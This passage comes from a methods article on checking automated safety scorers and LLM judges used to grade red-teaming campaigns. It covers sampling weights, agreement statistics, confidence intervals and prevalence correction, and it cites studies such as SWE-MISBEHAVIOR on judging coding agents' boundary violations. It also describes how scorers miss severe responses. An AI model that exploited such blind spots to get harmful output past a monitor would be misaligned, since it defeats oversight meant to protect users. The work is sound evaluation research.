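A random sample of the log reflects how often each attacker was selected. In Horal and colleagues' simulation, the bandit rule allocated 200 conversations, including 57 to one attacker and 4 to another. A random sample of 50 would include about 14 from the first attacker and one from the second. The scorer's mistakes also affect this imbalance, since the planner gives fewer attempts to an attacker whose severe responses the scorer misses.

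Suppose the 1,000 responses in the earlier example came from two attackers, A and B, and the planner favoured A. The team now labels 202 responses from four strata, rather than only flagged responses. It weights each labelled response by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, the team labelled one in three of A's flagged responses, so each of those labelled responses counts as three.

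| Stratum | In the log | Labelled | Weight | Severe among labelled | Estimated severe in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flagged | 180 | 60 | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| A, not flagged | 620 | 62 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B, flagged | 20 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B, not flagged | 180 | 60 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 202 | | 71 | 200 |

The weighted estimate of sensitivity is

$$\widehat{\text{sensitivity}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i h_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

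where *π_i* is item *i*'s chance of selection, *h_i* is 1 if humans call it severe and 0 otherwise, and *s_i* is 1 if the scorer flagged it and 0 otherwise. Here that gives (150 + 10) / 200, or 80%. Without weights it would be 60 / 71, or 85%. The weights matter even more for the share of responses that are severe, which is 20% with them and 35% without.

The scorer's estimated sensitivity is 94% for attacker A (150 of 160 severe responses detected) and 25% for attacker B (10 of 40). Both attackers elicit severe responses in 20% of attempts, but the scorer rates 22.5% of A's attempts and 10% of B's as severe. If the two had made equal numbers of attempts, the scorer's overall sensitivity would have been about 59% instead of 80%.

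A single label can noticeably change these estimates. The one severe response found among A's unflagged responses represents ten, and finding a second would lower the estimated overall sensitivity from 80% to 76%.

Weights correct for the team's choice of which responses to label, but they can't fully correct for the planner's choice of which attackers to run. At each attempt, the bandit rule selects one attacker and gives the others zero probability, so inverse-probability weights are undefined for those others. The team can reweight by attacker, as in the equal-attempts calculation, only if the log has enough responses from every attacker.

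Reserving part of the campaign avoids this. For a randomly chosen tenth of attempts, for example, the software can ignore the index and pick an attacker uniformly at random. The team can then check the scorer on responses from attackers that were chosen without using its scores. Some of these attempts will go to attackers that look unpromising. With 1,000 attempts and seven attackers, each attacker would make about 14 of the reserved attempts, which is too few for a precise figure on any one of them. If the attackers learn during the campaign, earlier scores will still influence the reserved responses.

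### Why tuning and validation sets must differ

A team that adjusts a scorer until it agrees with a set of labels can't use the same labels to measure the result, because some of the improvement is luck. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 50 labelled examples, and each prompt agrees with people on 70% of responses in the long run. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will score about 80% on those examples on average, but 70% on new ones.

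The team needs a tuning set for adjusting the scorer and a validation set that stays unused until the scorer is fixed. Choosing the cutoff counts as tuning. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a cutoff after seeing the results can exaggerate accuracy, especially in small studies. Attackers often send many variations of one request, so all attempts at the same request belong in the same set. Otherwise the validation set will contain near-copies of the tuning examples.

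Wahi's September 2026 paper reports much lower agreement on the full dataset than on the examples used to tune the judge. A language model rated code directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi tuned its prompt on 15 directories until 80% of its ratings exactly matched the human ones. With the same prompt, the model matched 51.9% of the reference ratings on the full set of 54 repositories. If it again matched 12 of the 15 tuning directories, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

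Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54. The reference ratings for the other 39 came from a language model that Wahi had tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. The judge's agreement could have fallen because its prompt fit the 15 examples too closely, because the reference changed from people to a model, or both. The 51.9% may also be slightly high, because Wahi tested six versions of the prompt on all 54 and this was the best result. Using a validation set repeatedly in this way turns it into another tuning set.

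Small validation sets also make improvement hard to confirm. Wahi's largest test suite had 100 cases, 19 of them held out from tuning. After one round of optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result in the paper that supports a claim of generalisation, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case moved the result by 12 to 25 points.

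### How many annotators, and with what expertise

A team that can collect 300 labels could have one person label 300 responses or three people each label the same 100. Using one annotator covers more of the scorer's behaviour, but when the scorer and annotator disagree, the team can't tell whether the scorer is wrong or the annotator's judgement is unusual. Using three shows how much annotators disagree with each other but covers only a third as many responses.

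*AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. In simulations, panels of three annotators used labels most efficiently, and larger panels helped only modestly. Tasks with yes-or-no labels, or with few annotators per item, required more items.

Other purposes can require far more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters a reliable statistical comparison needs. When the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number by one measure rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

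Few red teams have the resources for that. A reasonable compromise is for two or three people to label a random part of the sample and one person to label the rest. The team should then describe the result as agreement with those annotators, not with people in general.

Annotators need to know the written criterion and, for technical harms, the subject. In one of Wahi's examples, a language model rated a backend service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style. A human expert gave it 1 because the service never released the memory it used and would crash under sustained load. An annotator with no programming experience might have made the same mistake as the model. Malicious code and chemical instructions pose a similar problem, because how dangerous a response looks may not show whether it would work.

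### When annotators disagree

Adjudication corrects labels that are wrong because an annotator misread a transcript or forgot a rule. If the criterion has a gap, the team should rewrite it and relabel the affected items. Some responses will remain borderline even when everyone has read them carefully and understood the rules.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater might consider more than one grade correct. Suppose ten people read a response. Four consider only "severe" reasonable, three consider only "not severe" reasonable, and three would accept either. If each person has to choose one label, the last three could all choose "not severe", giving it a six-to-four majority, or all choose "severe", giving it a seven-to-three majority. A language model that would also accept either label could choose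 differently from the majority, and the comparison would count this as an error.

Guerdan and colleagues compared nine language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual single-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by a method that records every grade a rater considers reasonable. On a toxicity task, the judge that the single-choice method ranked second from last ranked first under the other method.

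However, the human datasets contained only single-choice labels, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted another grade, and they tested a range of assumptions. The results show how badly single-choice labels can mislead, but not how often they do in red teaming.

One paper recommends telling raters what to do when more than one grade is reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option to yes/no questions. If that isn't possible, raters can select every grade they find reasonable, though this may take more effort. A team that already has single-choice labels can collect both single-choice and select-all labels for a small subset. In the paper's experiments, 100 items labelled both ways were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

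How to combine the labels depends on what the team will do with them. An average gives a typical grade, but a response graded 0 and 5 gets the same 2.5 as one graded 2 and 3. Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires a single label for each response, which a majority vote or an adjudicator can provide. Genuine splits should be kept because a safety team may want to treat a response as severe if even a third of annotators consider that reasonable. Saving every original label lets the team use any of these methods. The team should choose its main rule before seeing the scorer's grades, and it can then report how much the result changes if the borderline cases are labelled the other way.

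Adjudication can also bias the comparison if it covers only items where the human and the scorer disagree. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert reviewed a subset focused on disagreements between people and models, and found some cases that the human annotators had overlooked. Such a review can improve the labels. But correcting a yes-or-no human label on a disputed item always makes it match the scorer's, so reviewing only these items can raise measured agreement but never lower it. It also misses errors that the human and the scorer share. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements as well would expose some of these shared errors.

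### A typical small validation

In *CHASE* (June 2026), Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues trained an attacker and a defending model against each other. The attacker's reward was the product of two automated scores. One measured whether the target avoided refusing and gave specific, convincing content. The other, from a language-model judge, measured how fully the response did what the original request asked. The team checked only this second score against human labels.

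One study used prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, to build a sample of 100 prompt-response pairs. The responses included model outputs, human-written answers and synthetic examples of successful attacks. Three co-authors graded every pair from 0 for an explicit refusal to 5 for a complete answer. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of annotators was .484, .702 and .467. The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of .841 with the mean human grade and a mean absolute error of .169.

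These figures are different statistics, so they don't show that the judge agreed with people better than people agreed with one another. Unweighted kappa counts grades of 1 and 2 as just as much of a disagreement as grades of 0 and 5, and the paper doesn't mention using a weighted form. Pearson correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so small disagreements lower it only slightly. The mean of three grades is also less noisy than any one person's grade. A fairer test would correlate each annotator's grades with the mean of the other two annotators' grades, and the judge's scores with those same means.

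The average error of .169 is also hard to interpret because the paper does not state which scale it uses. The judge's scores run from 0 to 1 and the human grades from 0 to 5. If the error is on the 0-to-1 scale, it would be about 0.85 points on the human scale.

The results do support the limited conclusion that, on a varied set of responses, the judge's scores rose and fell much as the co-authors' grades did. The choice of responses probably increased the agreement, since plain refusals and complete answers are easy to tell apart. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same effect in medical studies that compare very sick patients with very healthy people. In one review of 184 diagnostic studies, those that recruited patients separately from healthy people overestimated performance about threefold.

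Markasserithodi and colleagues call the judge a "highly reliable proxy for human evaluation" during training, but their evidence does not support a claim that strong. The 100 pairs were not a random sample of the attacker's training attempts, and the grades measured how completely a response answered the request, not how much harm it could do. Testing the claim would require human labels on responses drawn at random from the training run, including some that the judge scored near zero.

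## Which agreement statistics matter, and what can a small sample show?

The kappas, the correlation and the average error in the *CHASE* validation measure different things. A scorer can do well on one and badly on another, even when its mistakes follow a simple pattern. Suppose a scorer always gives one grade more than a person would. Here are ten invented responses on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 and above counts as severe:

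| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Scorer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The scorer puts the responses in exactly the right order. It also reports that 50% of them are severe, when the person called 30% severe. Six common statistics give very different impressions of it:

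| Statistic | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often are the two grades identical? | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | How much more often than chance are they identical? | −.19 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | How close are the grades compared with chance, if large gaps count most? | .79 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How consistent are the labels from any number of raters? | .77 |
| Rank correlation | Do both order the responses in the same way? | 1.00 |
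| Mean signed error | Does the scorer grade too high or too low on average? | +1 |

### How to compute them

Raw agreement, *P_o*, is the share of responses that get the same grade from both raters. Cohen's kappa compares it with *P_e*, the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own grade frequencies but assigned the grades at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

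Here *p_k* is the share of responses to which the person gives grade *k*, and *q_k* is the scorer's share. In the example, *P_e* is .16 and *P_o* is 0, so kappa is −.16/.84, or −.19.

Quadratic-weighted kappa squares the gap between the grades, so a gap of two counts four times as much as a gap of one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

*O_ij* is the share of responses that the person grades *i* and the scorer grades *j*, and *E_ij* is the share expected by chance. In the example, the average squared gap is 1 and the average expected by chance is 4.68, which gives 1 − 1/4.68 = .79. Squaring the gaps assumes that the grades are equally spaced, as does averaging the grades.

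Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D_o* is the average disagreement between labels on the same response. *D_e* is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of who gave them. If disagreement is measured as the squared difference between labels, *D_o* is 1 and *D_e* is 4.4 in the example. Alpha works with more than two raters and with missing labels, and the analyst can choose a measure of disagreement that suits categories or ordered grades.

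Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the scorer's grades and the ranks of the person's, with tied responses given their average rank. Adding the same amount to every grade doesn't change the ranks, so this statistic can't detect a constant shift. Mean signed error, the average of the scorer's grade minus the person's, can detect one. But it is zero for a scorer that is two grades too high half the time and two too low the other half, so analysts also need the average absolute error.

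The shifted scorer could still rank attackers by mean grade, but it could not give a correct severe rate. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between correlation and agreement when 54 language models compared answers with a reference answer. Of the 36 models whose scores correlated at .80 or better with the average human score, nine failed a test based on kappa. The paper also repeats a popular scale on which a kappa between .61 and .80 is "substantial". The shifted scorer's weighted kappa would fall in that range, even though all of its grades are wrong.

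High repeatability cannot replace any of these measures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that gave almost the same verdicts when rerun but still strongly favoured the answer in a particular position.

### One hundred labels and two severe answers

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) grades the severity of factual errors. Pairs of language models graded answers from 21 open-weight models on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (major fabrication), in half-point steps. In a pilot, one expert graded 100 answers on the same scale. A fabricated court ruling is a different kind of harm from working malicious code, and the judges' error rates may be quite different on red-teaming transcripts. The agreement arithmetic still applies to red teaming because it uses only the counts of matching and mismatching labels, and in both settings a cutoff separates a few severe cases from many others.

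With the cutoff at 2.5, a "substantial" error, Wang reports a sensitivity of 1.000, a specificity of .908 and a precision of .182. The paper doesn't print the counts behind these rates, but only one set of whole numbers adding up to 100 fits them:

| | Expert: severe | Expert: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges: severe | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Judges: not severe | 0 | 89 | 89 |
| Total | 2 | 98 | 100 |

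Specificity is 89/98 and precision is 2/11, as reported. Raw agreement is (2 + 89)/100, or 91%. Chance agreement is high because both raters call most answers not severe:

$$P_e = 0.02 \times 0.11 + 0.98 \times 0.89 = 0.874, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.91 - 0.874}{1 - 0.874} \approx 0.28$$

The same table gives an agreement of 91%, which sounds good, and a kappa of .28, which sounds poor. The judges found both severe answers and raised nine false alarms. Those two counts matter most, and they are easier to understand than either statistic.

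Wang concludes that the judges catch every response a human would flag as severe, but flag about five times too many. The pilot supports the second conclusion much better, because that conclusion rests on 98 answers and the first rests on only two. An expert review of 340 answers that the judges had graded 2.0 also suggests that they over-flag, since 33.5% deserved no more than 0.5. In a separate study of 519 answers, the scores of three experts each had a rank correlation of .77 to .80 with the judges' scores. Like the shifted scorer, these judges order answers fairly well but report too many severe ones.

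### Kappa depends on how common severe responses are

Kappa would change if the judges kept the same sensitivity and specificity but graded a different mix of answers. These figures hold sensitivity at 100% and specificity at 90.8%:

| Share of answers that are severe | Raw agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | .28 | 18% |
| 10% | 92% | .66 | 55% |
| 30% | 94% | .86 | 82% |
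| 50% | 95% | .91 | 92% |

The judges recognise severe and harmless answers equally well in every row. A kappa from a sample with many severe responses, such as one that oversamples flagged responses, therefore does not apply to the whole log unless the analyst weights the sample. For the same reason, a lower kappa on a robust target than on a weak one does not show that the scorer is less accurate on the robust target's responses.

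Kappa can be negative even when raw agreement is high. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested language models as judges of boundary violations by coding agents, and several had near-zero or negative kappas on some types of violation. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations. Rarity does lower kappa, but a negative value is still a reason to doubt the judge. If people find 2 violations in 100 episodes, and the judge misses both and flags 2 other episodes, raw agreement is 96% and kappa is −.02.

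Some researchers replace kappa with statistics that are less sensitive to prevalence. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 rather than kappa for its skewed validation sets. PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus one. AC1 has the same form as kappa but uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which is small when nearly all labels are the same. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) instead recommends choosing between judges by the average of their sensitivity and specificity.

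The table tests these alternatives by comparing the *ERRORQUAKE* judges with a useless scorer, one that never calls anything severe, on the same 100 answers.

| Statistic | *ERRORQUAKE* judges | Scorer that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 91% | 98% |
| PABAK | .82 | .96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | .90 | .98 |
| Cohen's kappa | .28 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% |
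| Precision | 18% | undefined |

Raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 are all higher for the scorer that finds nothing. They correctly describe how often two raters agree, but not how well a scorer finds rare severe responses. Kappa and balanced accuracy rank the two scorers correctly. Balanced accuracy can't replace precision, though, because the judges score 95% on it even when more than four-fifths of their flags are false alarms. If a team publishes the four counts, readers can compute whichever statistic they need.

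### Intervals for small samples

A measured rate would differ somewhat in another sample of the same size. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. The textbook formula is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but for two detections out of two it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which shows no uncertainty despite the tiny sample.

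The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate *p̂* among *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is calculated from binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the one observed. For two detections out of two, that rate *s* satisfies *s*² = .025, so *s* is .158. The *ERRORQUAKE* pilot is therefore compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 16% to 100%. The Wilson interval is 34% to 100%. With only a handful of severe cases, the exact interval is safer because it guarantees at least 95% coverage, although this usually makes it wider. Wilson intervals have close to 95% coverage on average but sometimes fall short.

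Other results from the pilot are less uncertain. The Wilson interval is 83–95% for specificity (89 out of 98) and 5–48% for precision (2 out of 11). If the cutoff drops to 2.0, the reported rates imply eight severe answers, all of which the judges caught, and the exact interval for sensitivity narrows to 63–100%.

Larger samples narrow the intervals for some statistics more than for others. The table below gives 95% intervals for an observed agreement of 90%. The last two columns are for a hypothetical sample in which 10% of the responses are severe and the scorer catches all of them.

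| Labels | Wilson interval for 90% agreement | Exact interval for 90% agreement | Severe responses | Exact interval for 100% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74–97% (22 points wide) | 73–98% (24 points) | 3 | 29–100% (71 points) |
| 50 | 79–96% (17 points) | 78–97% (18 points) | 5 | 48–100% (52 points) |
| 100 | 83–94% (12 points) | 82–95% (13 points) | 10 | 69–100% (31 points) |
| 300 | 86–93% (7 points) | 86–93% (7 points) | 30 | 88–100% (12 points) |

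A sample of 100 estimates raw agreement to within about six points either way, but leaves a 31-point range for sensitivity, because only severe responses help estimate it. If Wang added 900 harmless answers to the pilot, the interval for specificity would shrink, but the one for sensitivity would still run from 16% to 100%. To show that sensitivity is at least 90%, a team needs 36 severe responses with no misses. If 2% of responses are severe, as in the pilot, a simple random sample would need about 1,800 labels to include 36 of them, which is a strong reason to sample flagged responses more heavily and weight the results.

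Kappa has an interval too. A rough standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-P_e}\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{n}}$$

For the pilot this is .23, which gives an interval from −.16 to .73. The scorer could therefore be anything from worthless to good by the standards of most papers.

Many analysts instead use the bootstrap, which draws items from the sample with replacement, recomputes the statistic and repeats this a thousand times or more. It works for weighted kappa, alpha and rank correlation, for which simple formulas are scarce. But it can't add information about rare cases. In the pilot, about 13% of the resamples would contain no severe answer, and the rest would all give a sensitivity of 100%.

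All of these intervals treat the labelled items as independent. Responses to the same harmful request tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger when the sample includes several responses per request. Resampling whole requests instead of single responses accounts for this.

### What an average can hide

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could judge chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis. They wrote 16 messages based on clinical case descriptions and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. They settled disagreements by discussion. Three language models answered the same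 questions, and their majority vote counted as the answer of a "jury".

The jury's overall kappa against the agreed human labels was .74. By question, kappa ranged from .34 for whether the reply embellished the delusion to .97 for whether it failed to suggest professional help. The jury's count of missing referrals would therefore nearly match the human raters' count, but its count of embellished delusions could be badly misleading, and readers couldn't tell this from the overall kappa alone.

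Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define, which is plausible. Rarity could also have contributed, although they chose kappa partly because they considered it robust to imbalanced labels. Knowing how many yes labels each question received would help separate these explanations. Each figure comes from only 64 replies to 16 messages, and the authors caution that the results for individual questions may change with more data.

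Pooling can also raise kappa above its value in every group. Suppose people answer yes to one question for 90% of responses and to another for 10%. A scorer that gives the same shares of yes and no, but assigns them at random, agrees with people 82% of the time on each question and has a kappa of zero on both. When the two questions are pooled, half the labels are yes, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to .64. This increase comes entirely from the difference in how often each question gets a yes, since the scorer still can't tell which responses should get one.

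The same can happen when a team pools attackers or targets. If one attacker nearly always succeeds and another nearly always fails, a scorer that recognises the attacker's style can have a high overall kappa without judging the harm. Computing the statistics separately for each group reveals this, but gives wider intervals.

### Agreement between people as a comparison

A kappa of .74 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree on the same task. A scorer with a kappa of .48 may be about as good as another annotator if two careful annotators reach only .50, but it is clearly worse if they reach .95.

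Kappas are comparable only when they measure agreement with the same labels. In the psychosis study, the two raters had a kappa of .80 with each other, while the jury had a kappa of .74 with the settled labels. Whenever the raters disagreed on a yes-or-no question, the settled label had to match one of them, so on average each rater disagreed with the settled labels half as often as with the other rater. That gives each rater a kappa of roughly .90 with the settled labels. This figure is inflated because the raters chose those labels themselves, but the gap between the jury and a human rater may still be larger than .80 and .74 suggest. Neither rater had clinical training, so agreement with them is not the same as agreement with a psychiatrist.

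An automated judge can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other, although human agreement is often called a ceiling for such judges. If half of all responses are severe and each annotator labels 95% of responses correctly, with independent mistakes, two annotators agree 90.5% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong. This gives a kappa of .81. A judge that is always right agrees with each annotator 95% of the time, for a kappa of .90. The judge's agreement is higher because only one person's mistakes can lower it, while both people's mistakes can lower the agreement between two annotators.

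Real judges do sometimes pass this mark. Han and colleagues measured an average kappa of .801 between pairs of experts, and five of their models had a higher average kappa with those experts, up to .813. In *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), three people and two language models judged whether 1,000 responses had refused to help with research misconduct. Kappa ranged from .852 to .894 between pairs of people and from .804 to .922 between a person and a model, so the pair with the highest kappa included a model.

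Such a result does not prove that the model is better than people, because a judge that misses the same things as the annotators will also agree with them closely. Han and colleagues note that unusually high consistency could mean that a judge is more reliable or that it oversimplifies difficult cases. Someone has to read the disagreements to tell which, ideally someone with more expertise than the original annotators.

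### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the human comparison into a pass-or-fail test. It asks whether a judge can stand in for one of the annotators. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the test then has four steps:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, check whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the remaining people. Ties count for both.
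2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as good, and the share on which the annotator is at least as good.
3. Test whether the judge's share exceeds the annotator's share minus an allowance, *ε*, for the judge's lower cost. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
4. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than one annotator on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on 85% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 90%. With *ε* = .2, the judge wins because its five-point deficit is well within the allowance. With *ε* = .1, the deficit is not significantly smaller than the allowance, so the judge does not win. Calderon and colleagues suggest .2 for experts, .15 for trained annotators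 and .1 for crowdworkers, on the grounds that expert labels cost more and are more reliable. A judge can thus pass while being somewhat worse than the person it replaces. A safety team may reasonably want a smaller allowance, since the harm from a missed severe response can far outweigh the cost of an hour of an expert's time.

The method scores the judge and each annotator on the same task, which is to match the remaining annotators. The *CHASE* figures were not based on a shared task. On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six language models passed, but many combinations of model and dataset failed.

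Their test needs the same people to label every item, but the follow-up, *AltRA-Test*, does not. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label to form a mixed panel, and recomputes Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if disagreement (one minus alpha) reliably rises by no more than 10%. For example, if the human panel's alpha is .60, the mixed panel's alpha can drop to .56. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 49 of those the mixed panel agreed better than the all-human one.

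One image dataset had known correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. Eight of the nine judge set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test becomes unreliable when annotators barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below .1, so the paper recommends using the test only when alpha is at least .2.

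Rare severe cases are also a problem for the original test. In a dataset of graded summaries, experts gave the top grade for factual consistency 89% of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always gave the top grade would pass, because it would tie with the annotators on nearly every item. A scorer that calls every red-teaming response harmless could pass in the same way. They correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that the severe items together count as much as the harmless ones. If two of 100 responses are severe, those two carry half the total weight, and the effective sample size falls from 100 to about 8.

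## How can a few human labels correct the reported severity?

A team that knows how often its scorer is wrong can use a short calculation to estimate what people would have found if they had graded every response. But the team estimates the scorer's error rates from a small labelled sample, and the uncertainty in those rates carries over into the corrected figure. Sometimes the result is so imprecise that the team would do better to ignore the scorer and report the human labels alone.

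### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A flagged response is either a severe one that the scorer caught or a harmless one that it flagged by mistake. Let *θ* be the true share of severe responses. By the law of total probability, the share of responses that the scorer flags, *p*, is the sum of these two groups:

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for *θ* gives the corrected rate:

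$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Statisticians call the denominator Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that flags severe and harmless responses at the same rate. When *J* is small, dividing by it turns a small error in the numerator into a large error in the result.

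Suppose a scorer with a sensitivity of .8 and a specificity of .9 flags 20% of 2,000 responses. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.20 + 0.90 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.10}{0.70} \approx 14.3\%$$

That is about 286 severe responses. The scorer would catch 229 of them and flag 171 harmless ones, which accounts for its 400 flags.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above. For this scorer the threshold is 33.3%. Raw rates therefore make a robust target look worse than it is and a very weak one look better, and a true gap of 10 points between two targets appears as only 7.

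The formula can also give an impossible negative rate. If the same scorer flagged only 8% of responses, the corrected rate would be −2.9%. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero, but a clearly negative result is also a warning that the measured specificity may not apply to this campaign.

### The uncertainty in a corrected rate

The scored responses and the labelled ones are both samples, so the interval has to count the uncertainty in each. Lee and colleagues use this approximation:

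$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of scored responses, *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of severe and harmless responses that people labelled. Suppose the team estimated sensitivity from 50 severe responses and specificity from 50 harmless ones. The 95% margin of error is then ±10.7 percentage points, so the corrected rate could range from about 4% to 25%.

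About 90% of that variance comes from the specificity estimate. Most responses are harmless, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects a large number of them. The scorer classified 45 of the 50 harmless responses correctly. If it had classified 43 correctly, the corrected rate would have been 9.1%, and with 47 it would have been 18.9%. Scoring more responses barely helps, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin to 10.4 points.

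For samples this small, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count and shifting the centre. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from 0% to 23.4%. They tested the method in 10,000 simulated repetitions for each of 21 true rates, using 1,000 scored responses, 200 labels, a sensitivity of .9 and a specificity of .7. The adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

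They also propose a way to divide the labels between severe and harmless responses. A pilot of perhaps ten of each gives rough error rates, and a formula then sets the number of severe responses to label out of a total of *m*:

$$m_1 = \frac{m}{1 + (1/p - 1)\sqrt{\kappa}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}$$

If the scorer is right about nine of the ten harmless pilot responses and eight of the ten severe ones, the method first adds one success and one failure to each pilot count. It then assigns 23 of 100 labels to severe responses and 77 to harmless ones, which reduces the margin from 10.7 points to 9.2.

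A red team can't choose in advance to label 23 or 50 severe responses, though, because it learns which ones are severe only by labelling them. At a true rate of 14.3%, it would need to label about 350 random responses to find 50 severe ones. A random sample of 100 would contain about 14, which happens to be close to the best split and also gives a margin of about 9.2 points.

### When human labels alone do better

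The scorer's 2,000 grades have made the estimate worse. The margin would shrink to 6.9 points if the team ignored them and reported the share of those 100 random responses that people called severe.

This happens because the Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to measure the scorer's errors. It doesn't use the share of labelled responses that are severe, which is the most direct evidence of the true rate. Instead, it estimates that rate from the scorer's flags, and dividing by *J* magnifies every error in the calculation.

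Lee and colleagues work out when the correction wins for a scorer with equal sensitivity and specificity, *q*. With many labels and an unlimited supply of scored responses, it has the smaller variance if

$$\theta(1-\theta) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

The condition gives these ranges:

| Sensitivity and specificity | True severe rates at which the correction wins |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17–83% |
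| 95% | 6–94% |
| 99% | 1–99% |

The correction is most useful when severe responses are common and the scorer is very good, and least useful for a robust target. If 5% of a target's responses were severe, 100 random labels alone would estimate that rate with a margin of error of 4.3 points. Using those labels to correct the rate from the HarmBench classifier, which had 97.4% sensitivity and 84.0% specificity in Gao's data, would give a margin of about 8.6 points, even with unlimited scored responses.

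### Prediction-powered inference

A method called prediction-powered inference, or PPI, makes better use of the same labels. It also works for an average severity grade, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula needs yes-or-no decisions. The estimate is the scorer's mean on the many unlabelled responses plus the average difference between the human grade and the scorer's grade on the few labelled ones:

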